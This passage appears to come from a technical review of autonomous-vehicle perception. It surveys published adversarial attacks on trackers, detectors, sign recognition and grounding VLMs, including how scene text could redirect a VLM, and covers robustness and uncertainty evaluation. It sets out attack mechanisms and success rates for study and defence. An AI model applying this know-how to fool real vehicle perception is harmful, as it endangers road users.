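Jia and colleagues tested two attacks, one that misleads the tracker and one that only hides the target, on 20 driving clips chosen by hand from a random sample of 100. They counted an attack as successful if, after it ended, the tracker could no longer match the target's real box to any existing track. The first attack needed two to three misleading images on average, and with three it succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. The second succeeded at most about 25 per cent of the time, unless it hid the target for as long as the tracker waits before deleting a track.

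A single misleading image was enough in 50 per cent of cases at one noise setting and in 30 per cent at another. The tracker that gave more weight to its detector had the lower rate, the opposite of what the example above suggests. With 20 clips, though, the difference is only four clips and may be chance.

These rates also depend on the detector returning the boxes the attacker wants. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ControlLoc* that the 2019 evaluation used boxes specified by hand. When they used the 2019 method to generate real image patterns, it worked in 20.7 per cent of digital tests and never with a real car. The near-100 per cent figure therefore measures how easily a tracker goes wrong once the detector has returned the required boxes, without accounting for the difficulty of making it do so.

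Ma and colleagues developed a stronger method and showed its patterns on a display at the back of a real parked car. They filmed the car from an approaching vehicle at several lateral distances, in three kinds of light and against six backgrounds, then ran the detector and tracker of Baidu's Apollo driving system on the recordings. The attack succeeded in 79 per cent of the recordings. It made the car appear to move into the vehicle's path more often (87 per cent) than out of it (71 per cent). An earlier version of the study, *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports a 77.5 per cent success rate with printed patterns in a much smaller test, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 version's statement that printed patterns are insufficient for this purpose.

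In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) attacked a different kind of tracker, the Siamese tracker, which follows a single object by searching each new image for the area that looks most like a stored picture of it. They projected patterns of light onto nearby surfaces to draw the tracker's box towards them. The attack succeeded in 89 per cent of real-world trials when they prepared the patterns in advance, and in 80.8 per cent when they computed them on the spot, but they ran at most eleven trials per tracker and method. Half of the failures with prepared patterns happened because other light, such as the tail lights of the car in front, washed out the projection, so the method would probably struggle in daylight. Ma and colleagues also object that automated cars use multi-object trackers, so it is uncertain how relevant this result is to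 driving.

### Swapping two people without touching the image

An attacker can also fool the tracker without attacking the detector. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) had one person move so that the tracker gave that person's identity to someone nearby. Every box marked a real person, but the tracker made an error when matching boxes to identities.

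A tracker can confuse two people because it matches predicted boxes to detected ones by the greatest total overlap, even if that gives one person a worse match. Suppose a jogger comes up behind a walker. Their boxes are 40 pixels wide, and the tracker predicts the walker at position 24 and the jogger at 30. In the next image, the walker is at 28, but the jogger has stopped at 10. Swapping the two gives a greater total overlap than matching them correctly, so the tracker mistakes each for the other.

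| Pairing | Jogger's box | Walker's box | Total IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.33 with the jogger's track | 0.82 with the walker's track | 1.15 |
| Swapped | 0.48 with the walker's track | 0.90 with the jogger's track | 1.39 |

The tracker assigns the walker and the jogger to each other's tracks. Software that predicts paths from past movement will then use the jogger's history to predict the walker's path. This is purely an identity switch, since the detector made no error.

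In simulation, Wang and colleagues gave the trackers perfectly accurate boxes. Against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings the attacker knew, the attack succeeded every time in all three test scenarios. The same movements worked in 45 to 93 per cent of cases against five other trackers whose workings the attacker didn't know. People who tried comparable movements in front of a real camera, without a computer to guide them, succeeded in 0 to 45 per cent of attempts. StrongSORT, which also compares people's appearance and adjusts how much it trusts each detection, resisted the movements in nearly every setting.

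The results of the four studies are easier to compare when grouped by whether the attacker knew the inner workings of the software (a white-box attack) or not (a black-box attack).

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | White-box | Recorded clips, boxes specified by hand | Nearly 100% with three images |
| Ma and colleagues | White-box detector, partly known tracker | Digitally altered clips | 98.1% |
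| Ma and colleagues | White-box detector, partly known tracker | Recordings of a real car | 79% |
| Muller and colleagues | The same tracker or a related one | Recordings with projected light | 80.8–89% |
| Wang and colleagues | White-box | Simulation with perfect boxes | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Black-box | Simulation with perfect boxes | 45–93% |
| Wang and colleagues | Black-box | Recordings of real people | 0–45% |

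Attacks succeed less often as the attacker knows less and the test becomes more realistic. No real vehicle braked or steered in response to an attack in any of these tests. "Real-world" here means that the researchers ran the software on video of a physical scene and scored its output.

### Pictures and written words

A projected or displayed picture of a person may fool a detector without an optimised pattern, because detectors already put "person" boxes on people in advertisements. With the recommended settings, showing a picture on a roadside screen for 0.2 seconds is enough to start a track, which can last for two seconds after the picture disappears. If the car estimates distance from box height, it will judge a half-size picture of a person to be twice as far away as the screen. On a bend, this error may place the false person in the car's lane even though the screen is beside the road.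 Whether the car then brakes depends on the planner and on whether another sensor contradicts the camera.

Written text in a scene is a risk for vehicles that use a vision-language model, because the model learns to connect words with things and processes the words in the scene through the same network as the words in its prompt. A closed-set detector treats letters as one more texture. If the prompt asks for "the person about to cross", a vision-language model could select a notice about people crossing instead, and the grounding VLMs described earlier return no confidence score that could flag the wrong box. Training the model to ignore all text would not solve this, because a driver has to obey a sign that says "road closed". A misreading matters much more if the model chooses which object the vehicle reacts to than if it only describes the scene to passengers.

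### Why a fooled component may not fool the vehicle

A wrong bounding box changes how a car moves only if it passes the confidence threshold, matches or starts a track, lies in the planned path and persists until the car reacts. The software can stop the error at any of these points.

To hide an object from a tracker with the recommended settings, an attacker has to suppress the object's box in 60 images in a row before the tracker deletes the object's track. Jia and colleagues put the necessary success rate at over 98 per cent per image, which no attack had achieved when they wrote. Even at 98.3 per cent, a run of 60 successes would occur only about 36 per cent of the time if each image were an independent attempt. The true figure could be much higher, because a pattern that works in one image often works in the next. The protection is also weaker if the tracker deletes tracks sooner than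 recommended. Jia and colleagues note that real systems often do this, and one of their tests used a limit of only five images.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) evaluated three published methods for hiding objects such as stop signs from four detectors, together with tracking, planning, control and the movement of the car. It identified limitations that kept the methods from strongly affecting the whole system, and proposed a new attack designed around that system. The older attacks may have fallen short partly because their designers had aimed only at the detector. A designer who also accounts for the tracker and planner can remove some of the protection they provide.

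Ma and colleagues tested Apollo in a driving simulator. They inserted false tracks modelled on their recordings, rather than showing the simulated car any attack patterns, and checked whether the car collided or made an unnecessary emergency stop. The detailed results give an average rate of 77.5 per cent for these outcomes, while the introduction gives 84.4 per cent. Neither outcome occurred without an attack. If every simulated run started from a successful hijack, the chance that a hijack succeeds and then causes one of these outcomes would be roughly 0.79 × 0.775, or 61 per cent.

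Timing accounted for many of the failures in the simulator. At low speeds, a false track that had moved out of the way could expire before the car reached the real obstacle. At high speeds, the car could pass a parked vehicle before its false track had moved far enough into the lane. An error of the same size can be harmless at 10 km/h and dangerous at 50 km/h, or the reverse. Inserting tracks also bypasses any other sensor whose data might have conflicted with the camera's. In the 2024 version, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the full effect on commercial vehicles is not yet understood.

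### Tests on cars that people can buy

Traffic-sign recognition is one of the few functions that researchers have attacked in commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently misled one such car's system in real driving. The attack was black-box, meaning it did not require access to the car's software. The result shows that an attack can work despite changes in distance, movement and light, at least against that system.

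*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems, with more mixed results. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems but did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. The two studies are compatible, because an attack that works consistently against one car may not work against another.

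One potential major reason given in the 2024 study is spatial memorization, meaning that many commercial systems remember signs they have already seen. Suppose a car gets ten chances to read a stop sign as it approaches, and one correct reading is enough to store the sign. An attack then has to work all ten times to hide the sign. If it has a 90 per cent chance of working on each reading, and the readings are independent, the chance that it hides the sign throughout the approach is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

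The same memory makes it easier to trick the car into storing a sign that doesn't exist, because one false reading is enough. If a misleading pattern produces a false reading only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false reading in ten readings is 65 per cent. A system that waits for several agreeing readings would be harder to mislead but slower to recognise real signs. The number of images in which an attack fools the detector is therefore a poor measure of how the attack affects the car, and the 2024 study introduces new measures that take the memory into account.

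A sign stored by the car's software affects how the car drives only if the software acts on it. A driver can ignore a wrong speed limit shown on the dashboard, but an automated car may set its speed from the same reading.

### What attacks reveal about ordinary errors

In an attack, an algorithm or a person searches for a failure by trying many variations and keeping the ones that work. A success rate of 98 per cent means that 98 per cent of these searches succeed, but it is almost no help in estimating how many ordinary streets contain a pattern with the same effect. A successful attack does show that the wrong response is possible, and often how it happens.

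Some of these mechanisms don't need an attacker. Jia and colleagues broke an object's track in up to a quarter of cases just by hiding the object for a short time. They explain that the car sometimes changed direction in the meantime, so the object reappeared away from its predicted position. A passing lorry that hides a pedestrian while the car is turning could do the same. A jogger who stops abruptly near other people could also confuse a tracker.

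To measure how often trackers confuse people by chance, Wang and colleagues ran tests without an attack, in which two people crossed paths at random speeds and angles. The six main trackers confused their identities in 0 to 16 per cent of simulated cases and 0 to 20 per cent of real ones. DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies mainly on appearance, did so in 22.5 to 40 per cent of real cases. These rates are surprisingly high, but the researchers staged every crossing, and most pedestrians a car passes never cross paths like this in front of its camera.

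In the 2024 tests by Ma and colleagues, Apollo's perception worked normally in all of the roughly 40 recordings without an attack pattern. With so few recordings, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Neither study can provide a rate per kilometre, because that also depends on how often a car encounters such situations on ordinary roads.

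## How do detectors fail when conditions differ from training?

Cars encounter fog, darkness and unfamiliar streets far more often than they encounter attackers. To test detectors under such changes, researchers artificially corrupt ordinary images, collect images in real bad weather, run a detector on images from another city or camera, or vary several conditions in a controlled way. Most of these tests measure how far the detector's score falls. Few record whether a detector that loses a target draws no box or draws one on something else, which is the distinction needed to identify target confusion.

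### Artificial damage

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) introduced a widely copied test. It damages each test image in 15 ways, including noise, blur, artificial weather and compression, at five strengths each, producing 75 damaged versions. Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 15 kinds, because the test is meant to represent unforeseen damage.

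Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score over all 75 combinations. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) compares it with the score on undamaged images:

rPC = mPC / clean score

A detector that scores 40 on clean images and averages 24 on damaged ones keeps 60 per cent of its performance.

A detector can keep a larger share of its clean score and still perform worse on damaged images. On Cityscapes, one version of the Faster R-CNN detector fell from 28.5 on clean images to 14.7 on damaged ones, keeping 51.5 per cent of its score. Another fell from 36.3 to 17.2, keeping 47.4 per cent. Michaelis and colleagues therefore rank detectors by mPC, the mean score on damaged images, and give the ratio of damaged to clean scores as extra information.

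With ordinary training, Faster R-CNN kept 60 per cent of its score on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, 50 per cent on COCO and only 33 per cent on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in street scenes as a reason for the larger drop on Cityscapes. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. The PASCAL VOC score requires an IoU of only 0.5, while the other two scores average over thresholds up to 0.95, so a slightly misplaced box lowers them more.

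The amount of change in the pixels poorly predicts how much a detector's performance will drop. The detector still performed fairly well in fog, which alters the whole image but leaves local outlines in place. Impulse noise did far more damage, though it changes only scattered pixels. A stronger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, raised the ratio on COCO from 50 to 57 per cent. More complex later stages left it at about 50, presumably because they can't recover information that the backbone has lost.

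Michaelis and colleagues also tested a remedy, adding a copy of every training image with its textures replaced by those of paintings so that texture became a less reliable cue. The mean score rose from 12.2 to 17.2 on the damaged Cityscapes images, and from 18.7 to 26.2 in the thickest of three realistic computer-generated fogs. For a detector trained on real daytime images and tested at night, it rose only from 21.5 to 22.5. The remedy helped in every test, so gains on artificially damaged images are some guide to gains in real conditions, but they do not guarantee improvements of similar size.

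### Real weather and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night images from another collection, ACDC. The table shows how far mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell, first as a range across the five detectors and then by class for YOLO11m, which scored best in clear weather.

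| Condition | Images | All classes, five detectors | Car | Person | Bus | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 6% | 24% | 52% | 21% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 38% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 22% | 35% | 78% | 91% |

Night is clearly the hardest condition, though the size of the overall fall depends heavily on a few buses and trucks. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 persons but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and each class counts for a quarter of the average. YOLO11m's average falls by 54 per cent at night. It would fall by 27 per cent if the average included only cars and persons.

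The comparison also changes more than the weather, because ACDC has its own cameras and streets, and Mahin and colleagues did not test the detectors on its clear-weather images. The near-zero loss in fog could mean that fog is harmless, or that the foggy scenes were easy in other ways. The night test by Michaelis and colleagues isolates the effect of night better because it stayed within BDD100K. The score fell by 28 per cent in that test, from 30.0 to 21.5. Their tests in real rain showed almost no loss, but many of the "rainy" images showed only a wet road.

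As with artificial damage, the detectors rank differently by the share of their clear-weather score they kept than by the score itself. Faster R-CNN kept the most, 80 per cent on average, compared with 75 per cent for YOLO11m, but YOLO11m still had the higher average score in bad conditions, 50.9 to 45.0. DETR kept the least, 69 per cent, but it scored only 28 in clear weather, less than half as much as YOLO11m. It may not have learnt the task well in the 100 training passes that every detector received, so the result is weak evidence against transformers.

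### Several changes at once

On a real night drive, the season, traffic and type of street may also differ from the training data. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied five factors in a simulator: rural or urban scenery, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They tested driving policies, which are networks that turn a camera image directly into steering and throttle without drawing boxes. The results show how different changes combine, but not where a detector would put its boxes.

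Mallak and Maalouf ran 100 test drives per condition, each lasting up to 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds. Averaged over the policies, success fell by 31 per cent when the scenery changed from rural to urban, 31 per cent when day changed to night, and only 7 per cent in rain.

Changing the scenery and adding darkness together reduced success by 29 per cent, slightly less than the 31 per cent lost to either change alone. If the two effects were independent, the combined loss would have been about 52 per cent (1 − 0.69 × 0.69). Other pairs caused much larger losses, such as 81 per cent for a change from spring to summer combined with a change from day to night.

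Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting in cities brings out useful edges at night. One of their best policies succeeded in 61 per cent of urban drives by day and 85 per cent by night, which fits this idea. But the simulator builds its scenes from recorded drives, so the night scenes may also come from different, easier streets.

Such interactions increase the number of combinations that developers need to test. The five factors have 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, but a developer who starts from one combination and changes one factor at a time tests only nine. A detector could pass all nine tests and still fail in one of the other 87 combinations.

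The best policy trained from scratch on single images fell from 100 per cent success in familiar conditions to 63 per cent after one change in conditions and 49 per cent after three. Policies that used image features from large pre-trained networks still succeeded in 85 to 90 per cent of drives after three changes. The most successful of these took more than two seconds per image, which is too slow for driving, but the one based on the DINO network took about 40 milliseconds.

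### Open-vocabulary detectors in poor images

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) asked which part of an open-vocabulary detector makes it robust. They tested six families of detectors on images with added pixelation, heat-haze distortion or motion blur. They measured relative robustness, which, like rPC, is the score on damaged images divided by the score on clean ones.

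On pixelated COCO images, the ratio ranged from 0.14 for a small YOLO-World model to 0.88 for a version of GLEE with a large transformer backbone. Detectors with similar backbones usually had similar ratios, even when the rest of the network and the training data differed. Image damage affected the early layers of the backbone most. Describing the damage in the text prompt made hardly any difference, so prompting a vehicle's detector with "a person in a blurred street" probably can't compensate for a poor image.

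Detectors were very robust when an image had fewer than three objects to find, and became less robust as the number rose to about ten. They also handled large objects better than small ones. A test set of mostly large, isolated objects can therefore make a detector look much more robust than it would be on a busy street. Partial overlap between objects had little effect, which is surprising because duplicate removal can delete the box of a person in front of another.

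Pathak and colleagues also show pixelated images in which a detector draws one large box around a group of objects. Suppose five people stand side by side at a bus stop, each 40 pixels wide. A box around all of them is 200 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.2 with each person. By the earlier definitions, this is a displacement for all five. The car may still slow down for the group, but the tracker can't detect that one person has started to walk.

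Retraining on driving images helps, but the detector can lose much of its general ability. When Pathak and colleagues retrained all of the GLIP detector on BDD100K, its score on Foggy Cityscapes rose from 21.4 to 26.9, but its score on COCO fell from 46.6 to 3.0. They then kept the network fixed and trained only a small addition to its backbone, with about 1 per cent as many parameters. This version scored 28.2 on Foggy Cityscapes and 33.4 on COCO. The fully retrained detector remained better on BDD100K itself.

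### Letting the detector reject a scene

A detector that performs badly in fog is less dangerous if it can flag this so that the car slows down or hands over control. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduced a test for this ability, called Self-Aware Object Detection. The detector has to find objects, accept or reject each image, and give confidence scores that match how often its boxes are right and how well they fit.

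For driving, they trained detectors on nuImages and tested them on 45,000 images from BDD100K, so even the undamaged test images came from a different dataset. They also tested the detectors on damaged versions of those images and on 110,000 images containing none of the objects the detectors had learnt. A detector is penalized if it rejects a street image that is undamaged, lightly damaged or moderately damaged, or if it accepts an image with none of the learnt objects. It may reject the most heavily damaged street images without penalty, since they may no longer show enough to detect objects.

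Oksuz and colleagues found that an ordinary detector provides a good signal for this decision. They subtracted each box's confidence from 1 and averaged the three lowest results. If the most confident boxes score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the image's uncertainty is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.10. For Faster R-CNN, an image without known objects received a higher uncertainty than a street image in 97.3 per cent of random pairs. Averaging over all boxes lowered this to 84.1 per cent, probably because a detector may return up to 100 boxes for an image with a few objects, and most of them are noise.

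The uncertainty also rose with the severity of the image damage, so it could warn of conditions that degrade the whole image, such as thick fog. It is much less suited to target confusion. If the detector misses the man at the kerb and gives the photograph on the bus a score of 0.95, that high score lowers the uncertainty for the image. The images that the detector was supposed to reject contained no objects of the kinds it was trained to detect, so the test doesn't show whether the uncertainty would rise when a detector misses a single pedestrian in a familiar street.

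The requirement that confidence match how well a box fits its object is more relevant to the problem. A box around half of a pedestrian should get a lower score than one around the whole person, even when both labels are correct. In a presentation of *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Dokania, Oksuz and Joy list accuracy, calibration, out-of-distribution detection and domain shift as the parts of their overall measure, Detection Awareness Quality.

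Calibration scores can also mislead when a detector misses many objects. Mahin and colleagues grouped boxes by confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct boxes. For YOLO11m, the average gap was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night. The detector appeared slightly better calibrated at night, when it missed the most objects, because the calculation only includes objects that have boxes. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues argue more generally that the usual ways of evaluating detector calibration have led to incorrect conclusions.

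### What mAP hides

Suppose two detectors process the same ten images, each showing one person and one poster. Both find the person in eight of the images, with a score of 0.9. In the other two, detector A returns no boxes, while detector B puts a "person" box on the poster with a score of 0.7.

Detector A makes two omissions and detector B makes two substitutions, but both have an average precision of 0.8. When the boxes are sorted by confidence, the first eight are correct for both detectors, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.8. B's two wrong boxes come last, where they don't reduce the area under the curve. But they pass a confidence threshold of 0.5, so the planner receives them.

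Oksuz and colleagues recommend using the localisation-recall-precision error instead. It adds up the false boxes, the missed objects and a penalty for each correct box that fits loosely, then divides by the total number of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes. If the eight correct boxes fit perfectly, A's error is 2/10 = 0.2 and B's is (2 + 2)/12 = 0.33, which distinguishes the two detectors. But a third detector that put its two wrong boxes on empty pavement would also get 0.33, so even this measure can't distinguish substitution from displacement.

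A single score can conceal how a detector fails, as the results of Mahin and colleagues show. For cars, average precision fell at night by 22 per cent for YOLO11m and 25 per cent for Faster R-CNN. But the reported precision implies that the number of wrong boxes per correct box rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 for YOLO11m and from 1.1 to 4.5 for Faster R-CNN. For persons, YOLO11m's precision barely changed between clear weather and night (0.75 to 0.74), while its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36, so it mostly missed people rather than reporting them in the wrong place. These figures depend on the confidence threshold, and they don't show what the wrong boxes were on.

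### Where the box goes

Liang and colleagues come closest to answering that question by comparing six detectors and five grounding VLMs. They trained a separate adversarial patch for each model, using 1,324 ordinary photographs, each showing one person. The patch was a square in the middle of the person's body, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. In a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the patch would measure 20 × 20 pixels and cover a tenth of the area.

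Training adjusted the patch to lower the value that each model's box predictions depended on. This was the highest "person" score for closed-set detectors, the best match between an image region and the word "person" for open-vocabulary detectors, and the probability of the token that opens the box for the VLMs.

A patch may also cause a miss simply by covering part of the body. To allow for this, Liang and colleagues first put a plain grey square of the same size on the person and kept only the images in which the model still found the person. Their conditional attack success rate (cASR) is

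cASR = images in which the model finds the person with the grey square but not with the patch / images in which it finds the person with the grey square

If a model finds the person in 80 of 100 images with the grey square and the patch makes it fail in 20 of those 80, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 20 images, where the grey square already caused a failure, don't count.

The patches were tested on 331 new photographs from the same sources as the training images, and on 999 daytime street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, taken from moving vehicles. In the table, O, S and D are the percentages of counted images that ended in omission, substitution and displacement. The last column gives the share of failures in which the model still returned a box, calculated as (S + D) / (O + S + D).

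| Model | cASR, familiar | cASR, Waymo | O / S / D, familiar | O / S / D, Waymo | Failures with a box, familiar → Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 86.1 | 72.8 / 0 / 5.5 | 81.5 / 0 / 4.6 | 7% → 5% |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 38.7 | 62.2 / 0 / 3.1 | 31.0 / 0 / 7.6 | 5% → 20% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 80.4 | 53.5 / 0 / 8.4 | 61.2 / 0.5 / 18.7 | 14% → 24% |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 25.3 | 15.6 / 0.7 / 1.8 | 22.4 / 0.3 / 2.6 | 14% → 11% |
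| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.4 / 3.4 / 10.8 | 8.8 / 16.6 / 36.7 | 22% → 86% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 40.2 | 29.9 / 10.7 / 14.3 | 1.4 / 18.0 / 20.9 | 46% → 97% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 8.1 | 0 / 0.3 / 9.3 | 92% → 100% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 35.4 | 56.7 / 0 / 1.0 | 4.6 / 1.3 / 29.5 | 2% → 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 39.7 | 0 / 1.5 / 18.7 | 0 / 0.9 / 38.8 | 100% → 100% |
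| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 15.4 | 53.4 / 0 / 1.9 | 8.9 / 0.1 / 6.3 | 3% → 42% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 5.8 | 0 / 5.2 / 9.1 | 0 / 1.1 / 4.7 | 100% → 100% |

The first three rows are closed-set detectors, the next three are open-vocabulary detectors, and the last five are VLMs. Some models failed more often on the Waymo images than on the familiar ones, and others failed less often. Grounding DINO Tiny failed about equally often on both, but most of its failures produced no box on the familiar images and a wrong box on the Waymo images. InternVL3-2B failed less often on the Waymo images but produced wrong boxes far more often. The closed-set detectors still failed mainly by producing no box.

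Substitution, the form most like reacting to the photograph on the bus, was common only in the two Grounding DINO models, which put the box on the patch in 17 to 18 per cent of the counted Waymo images. For most of the other models, displacement accounted for nearly all the wrong boxes.

### Does the output format explain it?

Liang and colleagues attribute the way a model fails largely to the form of its output. A closed-set detector keeps or drops a box based on a single score, while in InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2 this depends on the token that introduces the box. A patch that lowers the score or the token's probability can remove the box. In the three VLMs that write coordinates as free text, the patch can only move the box.

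This fits the familiar images well. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2 failed almost entirely by omission, while the three free-text models almost never failed that way. But the attack's design explains part of the pattern, because the patches were trained to suppress boxes. A patch trained to pull the box to one side might cause displacement in every model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only suppression.

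The output format alone can't explain the results on the Waymo images, because each model kept the same format. InternVL3-2B could still omit the box on these images, but it did so in only 4.6 per cent of cases. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO both match image regions to text, yet the share of failures with a box fell slightly for YOLO-World and rose steeply for Grounding DINO.

A simpler explanation for the results of the two VLMs that output a box is that their patches stopped working properly. The patches were trained on ordinary photographs, where a person often fills much of the picture. A pedestrian 60 pixels wide in a street image 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to 14 pixels when the software resizes the image for a VLM. The patch is then 7 pixels across and has lost nearly all its detail. It may still shift the box but no longer suppress it. PaliGemma 2's failure rate fell from 55 to 15 per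 cent, as one would expect if the patch had lost much of its effect. The experiment therefore doesn't separate how a model behaves on unfamiliar streets from how well a patch carries over to them.

Boxes around small pedestrians also fail after smaller shifts. If a person is 14 pixels wide and the box shifts 5 pixels sideways, the IoU is 9/19, or 0.47, which counts as a failure. The same shift on a person 100 pixels wide leaves an IoU of 0.90. A box that only just passed with the grey square could therefore fail with even an ordinary colourful pattern, and the study did not test one to rule this out.

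Detector failures are also harder to classify, because a detector may return several boxes and a failure counts as an omission only if it returns none. Suppose a detector puts a weak false "person" box on a signpost whether or not the patch is there. If the patch suppresses the pedestrian's box, the failure counts as a displacement because the signpost box remains, even though the response hasn't moved there from the pedestrian. Street scenes may contain more objects that draw false boxes than photographs of a single person do, which could account for some of the change in Grounding DINO.

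The counted images are also a selection. InternVL3-2B found the person in about 95 per cent of the familiar photographs but only 28 per cent of the Waymo images, even without a patch. Its Waymo result is based only on the 305 images in which it found the person with the grey square. It found the person in slightly fewer images, about 276, without any square, so the square may have made some pedestrians easier to locate. InternVL3-2B failed on about 108 of the 305 images, and about 94 of those failures involved a wrong box. The roughly 720 images in which it failed without a patch would be more informative about distribution shift, but Liang and colleagues don't sort those failures by type.

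The failure rates also depend on the settings. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced Grounding DINO Tiny's failure rate on the familiar images from 63.6 to 4.5 per cent, so the patch had usually lowered the correct box's score without eliminating the box. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest failure rate on the familiar images under the original settings, at 9.2 per cent, but rewording the prompt raised it to 42.7 per cent. Differences this large make it risky to rank the models.

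Liang and colleagues' most useful result is that a model's usual way of failing can change almost completely from one set of images to another. A developer who sees only omissions in familiar conditions can't assume the same elsewhere. But the experiment doesn't show that unfamiliar streets alone cause the change, or that an ordinary poster would have the same effect as an optimised patch. Every patch was digital, and the researchers had full access to each model. Every image also showed just one person, the situation in which Pathak and colleagues found open-vocabulary detectors most robust to poor image quality.

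### A direct test with matched scenes

Researchers could test this directly by photographing the same scene with and without a distractor, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. At a test track, they would stand a dummy pedestrian at the kerb and take three pictures with a fixed camera. The first would show the dummy alone, the second would show it next to a blank panel, and the third would show it next to a panel of the same size with a life-size photograph of a person. Neither panel would cover the dummy. The researchers would repeat the three pictures at night or in fog, and then move to another scene.

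The blank panel shows how often any new object disturbs the detector, so researchers can separate that effect from the effect of the photograph. Real panels would also avoid the artificial edges that complicate experiments with objects pasted into images.

The main result would be the share of scenes in which the response moves to the distractor. A scene counts only if the detector finds the dummy when there is no panel. The response has moved if the detector then has no box with an IoU of at least 0.5 on the dummy but has a new one on the panel. Suppose 400 scenes give these results:

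| Result | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy found without a panel | 380 | 240 |
| Box moves to the blank panel | 0 | 1 |
| Box moves to the photograph | 4 | 12 |
| Share that moves to the photograph | 1.1% | 5.0% |

The detector misses the dummy in 160 night scenes even without a panel, which is an ordinary loss of performance. The smaller number below it counts cases of target confusion, which in this example is almost five times as frequent at night as by day. An mAP score would combine the two problems.

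The 240 night scenes are probably easier than the rest, since the detector found the dummy in them despite the darkness. The researchers should therefore also compare day and night using only the scenes where it found the dummy in both. Measuring rare errors would require many more scenes, and near-identical pictures shouldn't count as separate trials.

Researchers should report separately the scenes in which the detector boxes both the dummy and the photograph, because the planner must then choose between them. If the test used short videos instead of single pictures, it could also include the tracker and planner and record which object determines the car's speed. If the car brakes for the dummy when it stands alone but for the photograph when both are present, the confusion has affected the car's behaviour, even if the detector boxes the dummy correctly throughout.

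## Can a detector recognise that a box covers an unknown object?

A score for the whole image can warn of thick fog, but it is less useful when a closed-set detector puts a high-confidence "person" box on a kangaroo in an otherwise ordinary street. Catching this error requires a score for each box that measures how well its contents fit the classes the detector knows. A low score means the box may cover an unknown object.

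### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest such score is the detector's confidence. For each box, the classifier calculates one raw number per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The highest probability is the OOD score. This works only if the highest probability is lower for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones, but the classifier often assigns unfamiliar objects probabilities that are just as high.

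The energy score uses the size of the logits s₁, s₂, … as well as the differences between them:

energy score = log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Suppose the classifier gives one box logits of 8 for "horse" and 2 for "cow", and gives another box 4 and −2. Both boxes get a probability of 99.8 per cent for "horse", because the softmax depends only on the difference, which is 6 in both cases. Their energy scores are 8.0 and 4.0, so the second box can be identified as the weaker match.

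Distance scores go back a step, to the features from which the classifier calculates its logits. They measure how far a box's features lie from those of known objects. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, takes into account how much each feature normally varies. If the features vary independently, its square is the sum of

(difference from the class average)² / variance

over all features. Suppose a box differs from the average horse by 0.2 in two features, whose variances among horses are 0.01 and 0.04. The first difference adds 4 to the sum and the second adds only 1, because horses vary more in the second feature. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to the most similar known examples.

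### Measuring how well a score separates known from unknown

Most studies report two figures, AUROC and FPR95. For both, the software accepts a box as known if its score is above a threshold and otherwise flags it as unknown. At each threshold, recall is the share of known boxes that the software accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of unknown boxes that it accepts.

AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known box scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. If three known boxes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unknown boxes score 0.6 and 0.3, the known box scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

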